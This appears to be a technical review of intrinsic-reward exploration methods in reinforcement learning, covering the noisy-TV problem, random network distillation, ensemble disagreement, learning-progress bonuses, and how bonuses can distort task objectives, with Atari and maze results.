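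Results with robot arms are encouraging but so far come only from simulation. In *Learning to See through Action*, Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026) trained arms on intrinsic reward alone and used the resulting images to train a vision model. An arm rewarded both for images that were hard to reconstruct and for movements with unpredictable results produced a model with 14.5% less error than an arm rewarded for the images alone. Rewarding raw prediction error gave about half of that improvement, because it favoured large movements, which change the image most. To get the full improvement, the researchers had to reward errors relative to what was normal for each situation.

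Designers of walking robots have generally not relied on unguided exploration. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, argue that it works in simple environments but is unlikely to produce useful experience with a body that has many joints and falls easily. Their method learns a range of behaviours, and a user can later select one by specifying a reward. It uses recordings of human movement to keep those behaviours close to what people do. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*, applied this approach to a real humanoid robot, again using human recordings and adding penalties for unsafe movements.

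Methods called "unsupervised" in this literature can still rely on human guidance. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) had a real four-legged robot discover varied ways of walking from five hours of its own experience. The robot learned how to tell one gait from another, but it also received a reward for moving forward, and the researchers defined by hand which positions were safe. In *P-BFM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid to cross rough ground and found that, without further guidance, it could drift off course or step in place in front of an obstacle. They added explicit targets for its heading and speed, and trained it to meet them.

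## What happens when the world is unpredictable?

A bonus for prediction error is useful only if the errors shrink as the agent learns. Errors about random events never shrink to zero, so an agent can go on collecting a bonus for them without learning anything. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent finds a television showing static and never stops watching. Pathak and colleagues used the example of leaves moving in a breeze, which can hold an agent's attention for the same reason.

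### A coin and a lamp

Suppose an agent has two buttons. One lights a lamp every time, and the other flips a fair coin. The agent's forward model starts with even odds for each button's two outcomes and updates them from the results. The bonus is the surprise, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the result that occurred.

If the lamp has lit on all n presses so far, a simple estimate of the probability that it will light again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The agent therefore earns 1 bit for the first press, 0.58 for the second, 0.14 for the tenth and 0.01 for the hundredth, or about 10 bits in total for a thousand presses. The model soon learns that the coin is equally likely to land heads or tails, and no model can predict it better. The agent still earns about 1 bit for every flip, so it earns about 1,000 bits for a thousand flips. After trying each button once, the agent already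 expects to earn more from the coin.

With a perfect model, the expected surprise at an event equals the event's entropy,

H = −Σ p·log₂ p

which is 0 for the lamp and 1 bit for the coin. As Burda and colleagues point out in their large-scale study, the agent will then seek out whatever has the highest entropy.

ICM and most other curiosity modules use squared error instead. Suppose the coin appears on the screen as 0 or 1 and the model predicts 0.8. The expected squared error is

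0.25 + (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.34

The 0.25 is irreducible error. It comes from real randomness, so no amount of data removes it. The other 0.09 is reducible error, which disappears as the model learns to predict 0.5. Many papers call the underlying uncertainties aleatoric and epistemic. Only reducible error gives the agent a reason to explore, but the agent can measure only the total. Squared error also depends on how different the outcomes look. A coin that turns the whole screen black or white produces a far larger bonus than one that changes a single pixel, although both have an entropy of 1 bit.

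An event can be unpredictable for the agent without being random. Burda and colleagues warn that a poor learning algorithm, an overly simple network or a partly hidden environment can cause the same problem. The order of a shuffled pack of cards is fixed, but a player who cannot see it cannot predict the next card.

The reward itself causes this attraction, so better learning would not remove it. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove this for a machine whose alarm may ring once, at a time the agent cannot know in advance, or never. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice. It can have the machine report whether the alarm will ever ring, after which the display stays off, or it can skip the report and keep a display that responds to button presses with random colours. The agent already knows how the display works, so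 it has nothing to learn from the colours. Both choices give 2 bits of surprise at startup, but the working display then gives another bit every second step. Every policy that maximizes discounted surprise therefore skips the report. So does every policy that maximizes a count-based bonus over 64 steps or more.

### A television in the maze

Burda and colleagues had not noticed the problem in their games, so they built a test for it. They put a television in the nine-room maze, where PPO with curiosity had typically learned to reach the goal every time, and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically with both inverse-dynamics and random features, although some agents learned to reach the goal consistently with long enough training. The agents also received a reward for reaching the goal, which may be why some eventually got away from the television.

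ICM had worked with white noise over 40% of its view, but that noise contained nothing its inverse model could use to infer the agent's action. A new picture on the television does help, because it shows that the agent has just changed the channel. The encoder processes one image at a time, so to preserve this information it has to record which picture is showing before and after the action. The forward model must then predict the features of the next picture, which it cannot do, so the bonus stays high.

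ICM's encoder takes several frames as input, so it could record only that the picture has just changed, which the forward model could predict from the action. But the inverse loss does not penalize the encoder for also recording the picture itself.

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, found a trap of this kind in an unmodified Atari game by watching videos of a curious agent. In Bank Heist, the player drives a getaway car around a maze, looking for banks and avoiding the police. When the car leaves the maze and returns, the banks move to places the agent cannot predict. An agent with inverse-dynamics features and no reward from the game learned to drive in and out repeatedly, dropping dynamite whose explosions it also could not predict. Its score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, so the score alone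 would have suggested that curiosity was working, even though the agent covered much less of the maze.

### Predicting a fixed network

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, looked for a prediction problem that has no randomness in it. Their method, RND, works as follows:

1. Before training, the designer creates a target network with random weights and freezes them. The target turns any screen x into a list of numbers, f(x).
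2. A second network, the predictor, receives the same screen and produces its own list, f̂(x).
3. The agent receives a bonus equal to the squared distance between the two lists, ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².
4. The predictor trains on the screens the agent has collected, to make that distance smaller.

The numbers in f(x) have no meaning in the game, but they give the predictor something to learn about each screen. A network usually makes smaller errors on inputs that resemble its training data. Burda and colleagues tested this by training predictors on images of handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of examples of another digit. The error on new images of that digit fell as the number of examples rose. In theory the predictor could learn to copy the target on every input, which would end the bonus everywhere, but ordinary training did not generalize that far in this test.

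The paper lists four causes of prediction error, and RND removes two of them.

| Cause of the error | Forward model | RND |
|---|---|---|
| The network has seen few similar examples | Yes | Yes |
| The correct answer is random | Yes | No |
| The network lacks information or is too simple | Yes | No |
| Training fails to find the best fit | Yes | Yes |

In RND, the target always gives the same output for the same screen, so the correct answer is not random. The predictor receives the same input as the target, and the designer can make it large enough to represent the target exactly. In the coin example, a forward model has to predict which side will come up next. RND's predictor only has to match the target's output for the side that did come up, and it soon learns the outputs for both sides.

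A frozen target network cannot adjust to the range of values in a particular game, so its outputs might hardly differ between screens. Burda and colleagues therefore rescale every pixel by its running mean and standard deviation before feeding it to either network. They scale the bonus as in the large-scale study.

Their agent has separate value estimates for the score and the bonus. The score estimate stops when the game ends, but the bonus estimate continues into the next game, so an agent that dies in a risky jump toward an unexplored room loses only the time it needs to play its way back. If the score estimate also continued, the agent could collect an early reward, die on purpose and start again. Separate estimates also allow separate discount factors. In Montezuma's Revenge, raising γ for the score from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the results, while raising γ for the bonus as well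 made them worse.

### RND on six hard Atari games

Burda and colleagues compared RND with PPO alone and with a forward-model bonus. The forward-model agent differed from the RND agent only in predicting random features of the next screen from the current screen and action. All agents played with sticky actions. The table gives average scores at the end of training.

| Game | RND | Forward-model bonus | No bonus | Average human |
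|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,246 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |

RND made a large difference in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Venture, and little or none in the other games. In Private Eye it scored far below human players and below the 15,806 that Burda and colleagues list for the earlier pseudo-count method. In Montezuma's Revenge it was, to Burda and colleagues' knowledge, the first method to beat the average human without demonstrations or access to the game's memory. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. With no reward from the game, RND agents consistently found more than half the rooms, and one found 21. Most of these runs lasted almost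 two billion frames, about ten times the 200 million frames of the earlier tests with pseudo-counts.

The forward-model bonus did worse in Montezuma's Revenge than no bonus. By the end of training, the agent with the bonus was moving back and forth between two rooms. Sticky actions sometimes repeat the previous button press, so near the boundary the agent could not predict whether its next step would take it into the other room.

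A short calculation shows why the boundary was so attractive. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the step takes the agent across. The best possible prediction then has an expected squared error of

0.25 × 0.75 × d² ≈ 0.19·d²

where d² is the squared distance between the features of the two possible screens. In the middle of a room, an extra step moves the character by a few pixels, so d² is small. At the boundary the two screens show different rooms, so d² is large. RND pays almost nothing for either screen once both are familiar. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour from the forward-model agent in Private Eye and Pitfall!.

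The small amount of randomness from sticky actions was enough to trap a curious agent in a game that otherwise has none.

### When every picture is new

Static on a screen never shows the same picture twice, unlike a coin, which has only two sides. In random network distillation (RND), the target network's output for each picture is fixed, but the predictor has not trained on that picture and may predict the output wrongly. RND therefore stops giving a bonus for static only when the predictor has learned to predict the target network's outputs for static in general.

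Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested this in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders. They added an action that replaced the next frame with a tiled photograph from a standard image collection, and trained agents on the bonus alone. RND and inverse-dynamics curiosity did better than the methods that predict pixels when there were no photographs, but both got trapped when the photographs were added. The researchers suggest that RND remains vulnerable when a trap contains many different states.

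In *Beyond Surprise*, Le, Do and colleagues (2024) tested a version of the noisy television that the agent could watch from anywhere in a three-dimensional maze. At any step, the agent could choose to look at a fresh image of white noise, while reaching the goal was worth 1 point. PPO with no bonus reached an average of 0.85 in 4 million steps, and RND did worse. The researchers then gave RND a memory of its earlier prediction errors and rewarded the agent only for errors that the memory could not reconstruct. This raised RND's average to 0.9, the only result above that of plain PPO. The advantage was small and measured over five runs, even though the method was designed to resist this kind of distraction.

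### Asking several models

Comparing the predictions of several forward models can show whether more training would reduce an error. In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) train a group of these models on the same experience and use the variance of their predictions as the bonus.

Suppose three models predict the brightness of a pixel in a new room as 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9. The variance is 0.11, so the agent earns a bonus for visiting the room. After more training the models agree, and the bonus disappears. If they instead predict a coin flip, shown as 0 or 1, they might start at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, but with enough flips all three approach 0.5. Each still has a squared error of about 0.25 on every flip, but they no longer disagree, so the agent earns no bonus.

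Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta tested the method on Atari games with added randomness, on simulated bodies, in a maze, and on a real robot, which learned to interact with objects from scratch. Because the bonus depends on the models' predictions, the agent could adjust its policy directly to increase the bonus, without the slower trial and error of reinforcement learning.

The method assumes that the models start out different enough to make different predictions about what they have not seen, and that their predictions about noise converge quickly. With a picture of thousands of random pixels, each model may fit different chance patterns in the data for a long time. In the maze of Le and colleagues, disagreement also failed to beat PPO without a bonus. The method also takes a lot of computation. In the experiments of *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*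 (2020), the group of models had 26.47 million parameters, about ten times the 2.65 million in ICM's single forward model.

### Subtracting the noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues use one network that predicts both the next screen and how wrong that prediction is likely to be. For each pixel it outputs a best guess and a variance σ². If e is the squared error of the guess, the network learns by minimizing

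e/(2σ²) + ½·log σ²

A larger σ² reduces an error's contribution to the loss, but it also increases the logarithm term, which penalizes overestimating the uncertainty. The loss is smallest when σ² equals the average squared error. The agent's bonus is e − η·σ², averaged over the pixels, where the designer chooses η. For the coin, e and σ² both settle at 0.25, so the bonus is zero when η = 1.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested it in small grid worlds with four or six rooms, where one otherwise useless action filled about half of the agent's next view with random values. An agent with an ordinary error bonus visited far fewer states once the noise was available, while the agent that subtracted σ² explored almost as well as before. In Mario and Space Invaders, it did better than all the other methods when the photographs were available. For those games they set η to 2, so the agent loses reward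 when it sees a picture that the network correctly rates as pure noise. Part of its success there may therefore come from a penalty for watching noise.

The subtraction is correct only if σ² measures irreducible error alone. In a room the network has started to learn, σ² also comes to include some error that more training would remove, so the agent loses part of a bonus it should have had. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't guaranteed to separate the two kinds of error exactly, and that estimates of σ² can be unreliable in unfamiliar places, where an exploring agent most needs them.

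### Paying for progress

The oldest answer is to reward the agent for improving its predictions. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, observed that an agent rewarded for prediction error, a reward he had proposed earlier, will concentrate on inherently unpredictable parts of its environment. His new system had a second network that learned to estimate the world model's usual error in each situation. The agent's reward was the change in that estimate after each observation.

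He tested it in an artificial world with 100 states, where some reactions were random and others fixed. The error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster than when the agent explored at random, because the agent soon concentrated on the states where it could still learn.

Researchers now usually define learning progress as the gain in the log-probability of an observation after the model has trained on it:

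r = log₂ p_new(s′) − log₂ p_old(s′)

With the estimates from the two buttons, the first press of either one earns 0.42 bits, because the agent cannot yet distinguish the coin from the lamp. After 100 flips with equal heads and tails, the next flip still earns about 0.014 bits, because the model is still refining its estimate of the odds. A bonus for surprise would give a full bit for the same flip. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) describes the ideal case, in which pure noise earns nothing because it does not improve the model.

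To measure progress, the agent has to test the updated model on a transition the model has already seen. The same paper shows that when a network learns from examples in its input without changing its weights, its ordinary prediction errors do not, in general, provide this measurement.

A related bonus is information gain, which measures how much an observation reduces uncertainty about the model's parameters. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) prove in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that bonuses of this kind shrink to zero once the agent is certain enough about how the environment works. But computing them requires a probability distribution over possible models, which large networks can only approximate, for instance with a group of models.

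Even a reward for changes in belief can lead an agent to the wrong choice. Viteri and colleagues show that an agent may get more reward by learning less in several stages than by learning everything at once, because the rewards for the stages add up. They also prove that rewarding the total information gained avoids this problem if the agent does not discount later gains and there are finitely many possible worlds, each with some initial probability.

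### Learning-progress monitoring

*Beyond Noisy-TVs*, from September 2025, presents learning-progress monitoring (LPM), a method that is close to Schmidhuber's and works with images. LPM uses two networks. A forward model predicts the next observation, and an error model predicts the logarithm of the error that the forward model would have made before its last update. The bonus at each step is the error model's prediction minus the log of the forward model's present error.

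Suppose an update cuts the forward model's error in a new room from 0.2 to 0.1. The bonus is ln 0.2 − ln 0.1, or 0.69. In front of a television the error might be 59 both before and after the update, so the bonus averages zero however large the error is. LPM uses an average of earlier errors because a single comparison can give a negative bonus even when the model has learned something. The proof that the bonus is at least a fixed multiple of the information gained assumes that the noise follows a bell curve with the same spread everywhere, which is not true of photographs that appear only when the agent presses a button.

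The largest test of exploration alone ran each method ten times in a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit. LPM visited the most places in both noisy versions of the maze, averaging 1,434 when a wall showed random pixels and 1,340 when a photograph replaced the agent's view each time it stood idle. In the maze without noise, a method that rewards distance from earlier states did best, with 1,276.

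Another test used a simulated car in a valley. An extra control could freeze the car and fill the agent's observation with random numbers. The table shows the share of possible positions and speeds that five of the seven methods covered, averaged over five runs.

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-progress monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
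| Subtracted noise (Mavor-Parker and colleagues) | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Inverse-dynamics features, as in ICM | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Inverse-dynamics features lost almost all their advantage when the agent could produce noise, consistent with the 2018 maze test. The method that subtracts noise also lost more than half its coverage, although it had succeeded in its inventors' tests. LPM lost the least, but under noise it led disagreement by only six percentage points, and its result has a spread of ±14.6 points, so five runs are too few to tell which is better. Without noise, disagreement covered clearly more than LPM.

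LPM had the best score in four of six comparisons across three Atari games, each tested with and without photographs. The photographs lowered its score by less than 5% in Space Invaders and UpNDown and did not lower it in Ms. Pac-Man. In Montezuma's Revenge, LPM began to score within 20 million steps, while RND needed about twice as many or more.

### Estimating the error that will remain

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, April 2026) compares the model's present error with an estimate of the error that will remain after training. The method starts from the model's total improvement on everything the agent has seen. If the error on one transition falls from 1.0 to 0.6, then to 0.3 and finally to 0.1, the improvements of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 add up to 0.9, which is the first error minus the last. The agent can therefore receive one reward at the time of the visit, without testing the model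 again on its whole history.

The final error is unknown at that point, so a second network, the critic, estimates it. After each update of the world model, the critic trains on the error that is left. The agent's bonus is the error before the update minus the critic's estimate. This bonus would be ordinary curiosity if the estimate were always zero, and one-step learning progress if the estimate were the error left after a single update. Bhaskara and Wang expected the critic to learn quickly, since estimating how hard a picture is to predict is easier than predicting the picture.

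Their test is a grid of 30 × 30 cells. Each of the 450 cells in one half has a fixed pattern of 200 black and white pixels, while each cell in the other half shows a new random pattern at every visit. The agent starts on the noisy side of the border and takes 35,000 steps. The table gives the world model's final error on the cells with fixed patterns, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Final error |
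|---|---|
| Critic that knows the true noise level | 1.74 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| RND, given the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Random actions | 2.35 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| RND, given the picture | 6.84 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |

The critic's estimate for the noisy cells came within 5% of the true noise level after 400 steps. In the last 5,000 steps, the agent spent 71% of its time in the learnable half, compared with 53% for RND with positions and 43% for random actions. RND did well when its input was the position and badly when it was the picture, because only the picture was random.

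Random actions beat one-step learning progress here. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to the error after one update, which depends on a single random picture and so poorly estimates the final error. Random actions are also hard to beat in an open grid, where a wandering agent soon reaches the learnable half. It is harder to explain the poor result for visit counts by noise, since a count of positions does not depend on the pictures. The cause may be how the policy learned from that bonus, in which case the ranking would be less informative about the bonuses themselves.

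The critic's noise estimate can also include errors that further training would remove. Early in training, the critic learns from a world model that makes large errors everywhere, so its estimate for learnable cells rises at first, then falls as the model improves. In a larger environment, the estimate could stay high for much longer in places that are difficult but learnable. Bhaskara and Wang see it as an advantage that the agent avoids what its particular model cannot learn, but an agent with a weak model might then avoid places that matter for the task. They have tested the method only on this grid, where the world model receives the agent's exact position, and they list Atari and VizDoom among the next steps.

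## When does a bonus distort the task, and what does it cost?

A bonus can lead an agent away from its task even in an environment without noise. The agent learns to maximize the sum of the task's reward and the bonus, so it will give up some of the task's reward whenever the bonus makes up for the loss. The policy that maximizes this sum may therefore perform badly on the task.

### Staying away from the goal

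Suppose an agent stands in a room three steps from a goal worth 1, and reaching the goal ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, setting off at once has a value of

0.99² × 1 ≈ 0.98

The agent can also stay in the room and collect a weighted bonus b at every step. (There is no bonus on the way to the goal.) If the bonus never fades, staying forever is worth

b + 0.99·b + 0.99²·b + … = b/(1 − 0.99) = 100b

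Staying is therefore the better choice for any b above 0.0098. A bonus of about 1% of the goal's reward is enough to keep an agent that perfectly maximizes its training objective from ever completing the task.

The threshold is so low because putting off the goal by one step reduces its value by only 1%, or 0.0098. Any larger bonus makes the delay worthwhile, and the agent faces the same choice again at the next step. Raising γ makes the agent value distant goals more, but it also makes the distortion worse, because the threshold falls to about 0.001 at γ = 0.999.

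A fading bonus does less damage. Suppose the agent receives b/√n on its nth visit, counting each step in the room as a visit, and values the bonus as if it would stay at its current size. The agent then leaves when b/√n falls below 0.0098, which takes about 104 visits for b = 0.1 and a hundred times as many, or about 10,400, for b = 1. An agent that foresaw the fading would leave at the same point, because one more step in the room is worthwhile only while the next bonus exceeds what the agent loses by waiting. A thousand such rooms, each with its own count, could occupy the agent for about 104,000 steps even at b = 0.1.

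Caron and colleagues warn that a persistent bonus may bias the trained policy away from the best one for the task. They also describe the mixed objective as a way of solving a different problem, in which the agent maximizes the task's reward while collecting at least a certain amount of bonus. Choosing β has much the same effect as writing that requirement into the task, which few designers would do.

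A bonus can do harm without permanently changing the best policy. Even if it fades, it can distract the agent during training, and a reward that keeps changing is hard to learn from.

### When the best policy stays the same

A small enough bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. In the example, 100b has to stay below 0.98. In general, the extra bonus an agent would gain by switching from the best policy to any other has to be smaller than the task reward it would lose. Designers can rarely calculate either amount.

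The size of the bonus doesn't matter if some policy is best for the task and also collects the most bonus. No other policy can get a higher total of task reward and bonus, and any policy that ties with it must also be best at both. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, prove a result of this kind for a memory task and call it bonus redundancy.

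In the task, the agent sees ten symbols one at a time and then has to reproduce them in reverse order. Each correct symbol earns a reward, and the first mistake ends the episode. The screen looks the same while the agent answers, so the agent's actions affect what it sees only by lengthening or shortening the episode. Suppose the bonus is never negative and depends only on what the agent has seen so far in the episode. An agent that gets seven symbols right then receives every bonus it would have received for six, and perhaps one more. Correct answers never reduce the total bonus, and they always increase the task's reward. The mixed objective therefore has exactly the same best policies as the task, whatever the value of β.

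In another version of the task, the agent receives the whole reward at the end of the episode, so each correct symbol also delays the reward. Getting the tenth symbol right raises the reward from 0.9 to 1 but delays it by one step. The proof therefore requires γ to be above 0.9, as it was in the experiments.

Malegaonkar and colleagues tested two bonuses on this task with six kinds of network. One bonus, E3B, rewards observations that differ from earlier ones in the same episode. The other, NovelD, rewards a move to something less familiar, but only on the first visit in an episode. Neither bonus changed any network's success rate by more than eight percentage points. But NovelD's bonus was zero throughout, so only the E3B runs tested the theorem.

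The theorem is about the objective and does not guarantee that an agent will learn equally well with the bonus. It also covers a task in which the agent cannot choose which symbols it sees, so the bonus can neither distort the objective nor help the agent explore.

### Distraction during training

An extra reward can ruin training even if it leaves the best policy unchanged. Malegaonkar and colleagues show this with a second task, in which an invisible path leads to a goal worth a reward of 1. The path changes every episode, and a wrong step sends the agent back to the start. The agent has 128 steps to find the path by trial and error and remember it.

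In one version, the agent also received a reward of about 0.0008 each time it returned to a square it already knew. Malegaonkar and colleagues calculated, as in the example above, that with γ = 0.995 collecting this reward forever is worth at most 0.0008/0.005 = 0.16, well below the value of the goal. Yet the success rates of the five networks with memory fell from 14–20% to 2–7%. The agent can collect the small reward almost at once, long before it learns to reach the goal.

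This distraction was part of the environment's reward, not a novelty bonus, but the learning algorithm receives only the sum of the reward and any bonus, so a small bonus could distract the agent in the same way. A novelty bonus can also counteract such a distraction. When Malegaonkar and colleagues added E3B to the version with the distraction, the two best networks reached 55% and 62%, about the same as with E3B and no distraction.

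Both bonuses also helped when the agent lost 1/128 of a point for each wrong step. Without a bonus, the agents learned to stay on known safe squares, and none reached the goal in 20 million steps. With either bonus, they began to succeed again. NovelD's bonus per step was only about a third of the penalty for a wrong step, so it did not work simply by outweighing the penalty.

E3B's effect depended on how much the task's reward already guided the agent. The table shows the average success rate of the five networks with memory.

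| Reward from the task | No bonus | E3B | NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only for reaching the goal | 16% | 38% | 36% |
| For each step of progress along the path | 49% | 39% | 51% |

With the same bonus weight, E3B more than doubled the success rate where the reward was sparse and lowered it where the reward already guided the agent well. Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute the drop to the size of the bonus, which pulled the policy away from a reward that was already effective. In the sparse version, the E3B bonus was about 0.02 per step. At that rate, an agent that used all 128 steps would collect more than 2.5 in bonuses, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. E3B resets every episode, so its bonus does not fade over training as lifelong count bonuses do. The bonus may therefore have changed which policy was best as well as distracting the agent, and success rates alone cannot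 separate the two effects.

An entropy bonus can also distract an agent. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni, 2025) compared several bonuses on MiniGrid, using PPO and 40 million frames of training. In two easy tasks, always taking the shortest route meant giving up the entropy bonus. Agents with a large entropy bonus explored when they no longer needed to, or stayed in one part of the map, and so took longer to learn the best route.

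Agents given a compact description of the grid learned fastest in all four tasks with visit counts, whose bonus fades, and next fastest with ICM. When agents received images instead, those using counts of hashed images or ICM failed in every task except an empty room, and their policies stayed highly random until the end of training. Kayal and colleagues suggest that these bonuses could not distinguish a new situation from a trivial change in the pixels. The entropy bonus does not depend on recognizing states, and agents using it did slightly better than the others in two of the image tasks.

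Novelty bonuses may cause a similar loss in language models. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026), a paper on training these models to solve mathematics problems, reports that performance fell when the researchers added a novelty bonus directly to the task's reward.

### A reward that keeps changing

A fading bonus creates a different problem, because the agent's value estimates lag behind it. Suppose the agent has stayed in the room for so long, at b = 0.1, that its estimate for staying has reached the correct value of 10. The bonus then vanishes completely. Q-learning updates the estimate with

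Q + α·(0 + 0.99·Q − Q) = (1 − 0.01·α)·Q

With α = 0.5, each further step in the room lowers the estimate by only 0.5%. Although the bonus no longer exists, the agent stays for another 464 steps before the estimate falls below 0.98 and it sets off for the goal. With α = 0.1, it stays for about 2,300.

The lag can also make the agent miss a useful bonus. Burda and colleagues describe RND's bonuses as stepping stones, because an agent that learns to reach one new place can go from there to the next. The policy has to learn to reach each place before the bonus there disappears. Burda and colleagues trained agents on different numbers of parallel games of Montezuma's Revenge while keeping the rate at which the bonus faded about the same. The average score at the end of training was 10,070 with 1,024 parallel games and 7,570 with 32, even after extra training for the 32-game agent. The larger run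 used about ten times as much play, though, so it could have done better for other reasons.

Burda and colleagues also expected separate value estimates for score and bonus to make learning easier, since the scoring rules stay the same while the bonus changes. But when both estimates counted only rewards up to the end of the game, the agent with two estimates did slightly worse than the agent with one. This result doesn't support the idea that separate estimates help the agent cope with a changing reward.

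### Jumping over the skull

Burda and colleagues noticed that once their trained RND agents had all the points they could reliably get, they often began interacting with dangerous objects, which the paper calls "dancing with skulls". In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Agents in Pitfall! showed similar behaviour.

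The room example suggests why the bonus determined the agent's behavior at that point. If the agent expects no more points, it loses nothing by delaying, so the threshold for b is zero. Even a tiny bonus is then enough to determine what the agent does, and lowering β would not prevent this.

Burda and colleagues suggest that agents may be drawn to danger because dangerous states are hard to reach, and so are rarer in their past experience than safe ones. An agent that often dies when it jumps at a skull collects few images of itself in mid-air above one, so RND's predictor gets little training on them. The bonus recorded during one episode of Montezuma's Revenge fits this explanation. Eight of its labelled peaks came when the agent narrowly escaped an enemy, and four came when it lost a life. But Burda and colleagues did not test the explanation or report how often agents sought danger.

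Dying carries little penalty in a video game, and RND reduces that penalty further by letting the bonus continue after the game ends. The same attraction to danger could do serious harm in a car or a robot working near people. If an agent drives carefully, near misses are rare in its data, so a novelty bonus would be largest for them. The attraction could grow as the agent's record improved, because near misses would become rarer. A more accurate measure of novelty would not solve this, since a near miss really is unusual for a careful driver. The designer would have to penalize danger separately.

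### Bonuses against random actions on 60 games

Ali Taïga and colleagues ran the most direct test of how much bonuses hurt performance. They began in 2019 with a small set of Atari games and extended the comparison to 60 games in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2020). Earlier papers had combined their bonuses with different learning algorithms and amounts of training, so nobody could tell how much of an improvement came from the bonus. They tested each bonus on the same Rainbow agent, trained for 200 million frames with sticky actions. The agents with bonuses also used ε-greedy, so the ε-greedy baseline is the same agent with the bonus weight β set to 0.

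Following the usual practice, they tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge and kept those settings for every other game. The table gives average scores at the end of training for five hard games, then three easy ones. The pseudo-counts here use the original density model, CTS. Noisy layers add no bonus to the reward.

| Game | ε-greedy | RND | Pseudo-counts | ICM | Noisy layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
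| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,199 | 5,028 | 2,796 | 2,435 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,246 | 1,442 | 1,333 | 1,338 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 19,422 | 5,277 | 26,364 | 4,340 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,684 | 1,623 | 1,470 | 3,025 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,555 | 1,356 | 1,556 | 1,646 |
| Seaquest | 16,045 | 11,821 | 27,028 | 15,470 | 20,898 |
| Space Invaders | 4,172 | 3,232 | 2,229 | 4,936 | 9,719 |
| UpNDown | 38,976 | 22,559 | 14,959 | 24,751 | 43,346 |

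Every bonus helped greatly in Montezuma's Revenge, and the 2016 pseudo-counts did almost as well as RND. In the other hard games, the bonuses made little difference or lowered the score. (In the two not shown, no agent averaged above zero in Pitfall! and all scored about 34 in Freeway.) The results in easy games varied more. Pseudo-counts raised the score in Seaquest by two thirds but cut it by more than half in UpNDown.

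The scores for all 60 games show how often each method finished above or below ε-greedy. The remaining games were ties.

| Method | Games above ε-greedy | Games below ε-greedy |
|---|---|---|
| RND | 25 | 34 |
| Pseudo-counts with PixelCNN | 24 | 33 |
| ICM | 22 | 36 |
| Pseudo-counts with CTS | 18 | 41 |
| Noisy layers | 44 | 16 |

Many of these differences are small. If RND made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 34 would occur about 30% of the time. The result for CTS is harder to explain by chance, since a split at least as uneven as 18 to 41 would occur less than 1% of the time. A few losses were severe. RND cut the score in Chopper Command from 12,578 to 2,675, and CTS cut it in Elevator Action from 75,946 to 0.

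Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that bonuses can do harm by "skewing the reward landscape", whereas an agent with noisy layers is still trained to maximize the game's own score. This explanation fits the results, although Rainbow did slightly worse with noisy layers than with ε-greedy in tests by Dabney and colleagues.

### Would better tuning have helped?

Montezuma's Revenge rewards exploration unusually well, so settings tuned on it may be too strong for other games. Ali Taïga and colleagues therefore retuned RND and CTS on Pong, Asterix, Seaquest, Q\*bert and Breakout. Scores rose on those five games, but neither method did better on easy games outside the set.

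In the second search, the best β for CTS fell from 0.0005 to 0.0001, while the best β for RND stayed at 0.00005. Each was the smallest value tried in that search, so an even smaller bonus might have done better on these games. With β = 0, the agent would use only ε-greedy exploration.

More training did not change the overall result either. When Ali Taïga and colleagues extended some of the runs to a billion frames, scores on the easier games kept rising with every method, including ε-greedy. On most hard games, scores levelled off or fell, and only RND in Montezuma's Revenge clearly gained. The researchers suggest that once an agent stops making progress, its bonus may collapse, causing its score to fall.

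Rainbow may already provide some of the benefit of a bonus. It stores past experience and replays surprising steps more often than others, so it can learn from a reward it has seen only a few times, without a bonus to bring it back to the same place. Researchers originally classed these games as hard because DQN failed on them with ε-greedy, and a stronger learning algorithm may need less help. In Venture, for example, where PPO scored zero without a bonus, Rainbow scored 1,592 with ε-greedy alone.

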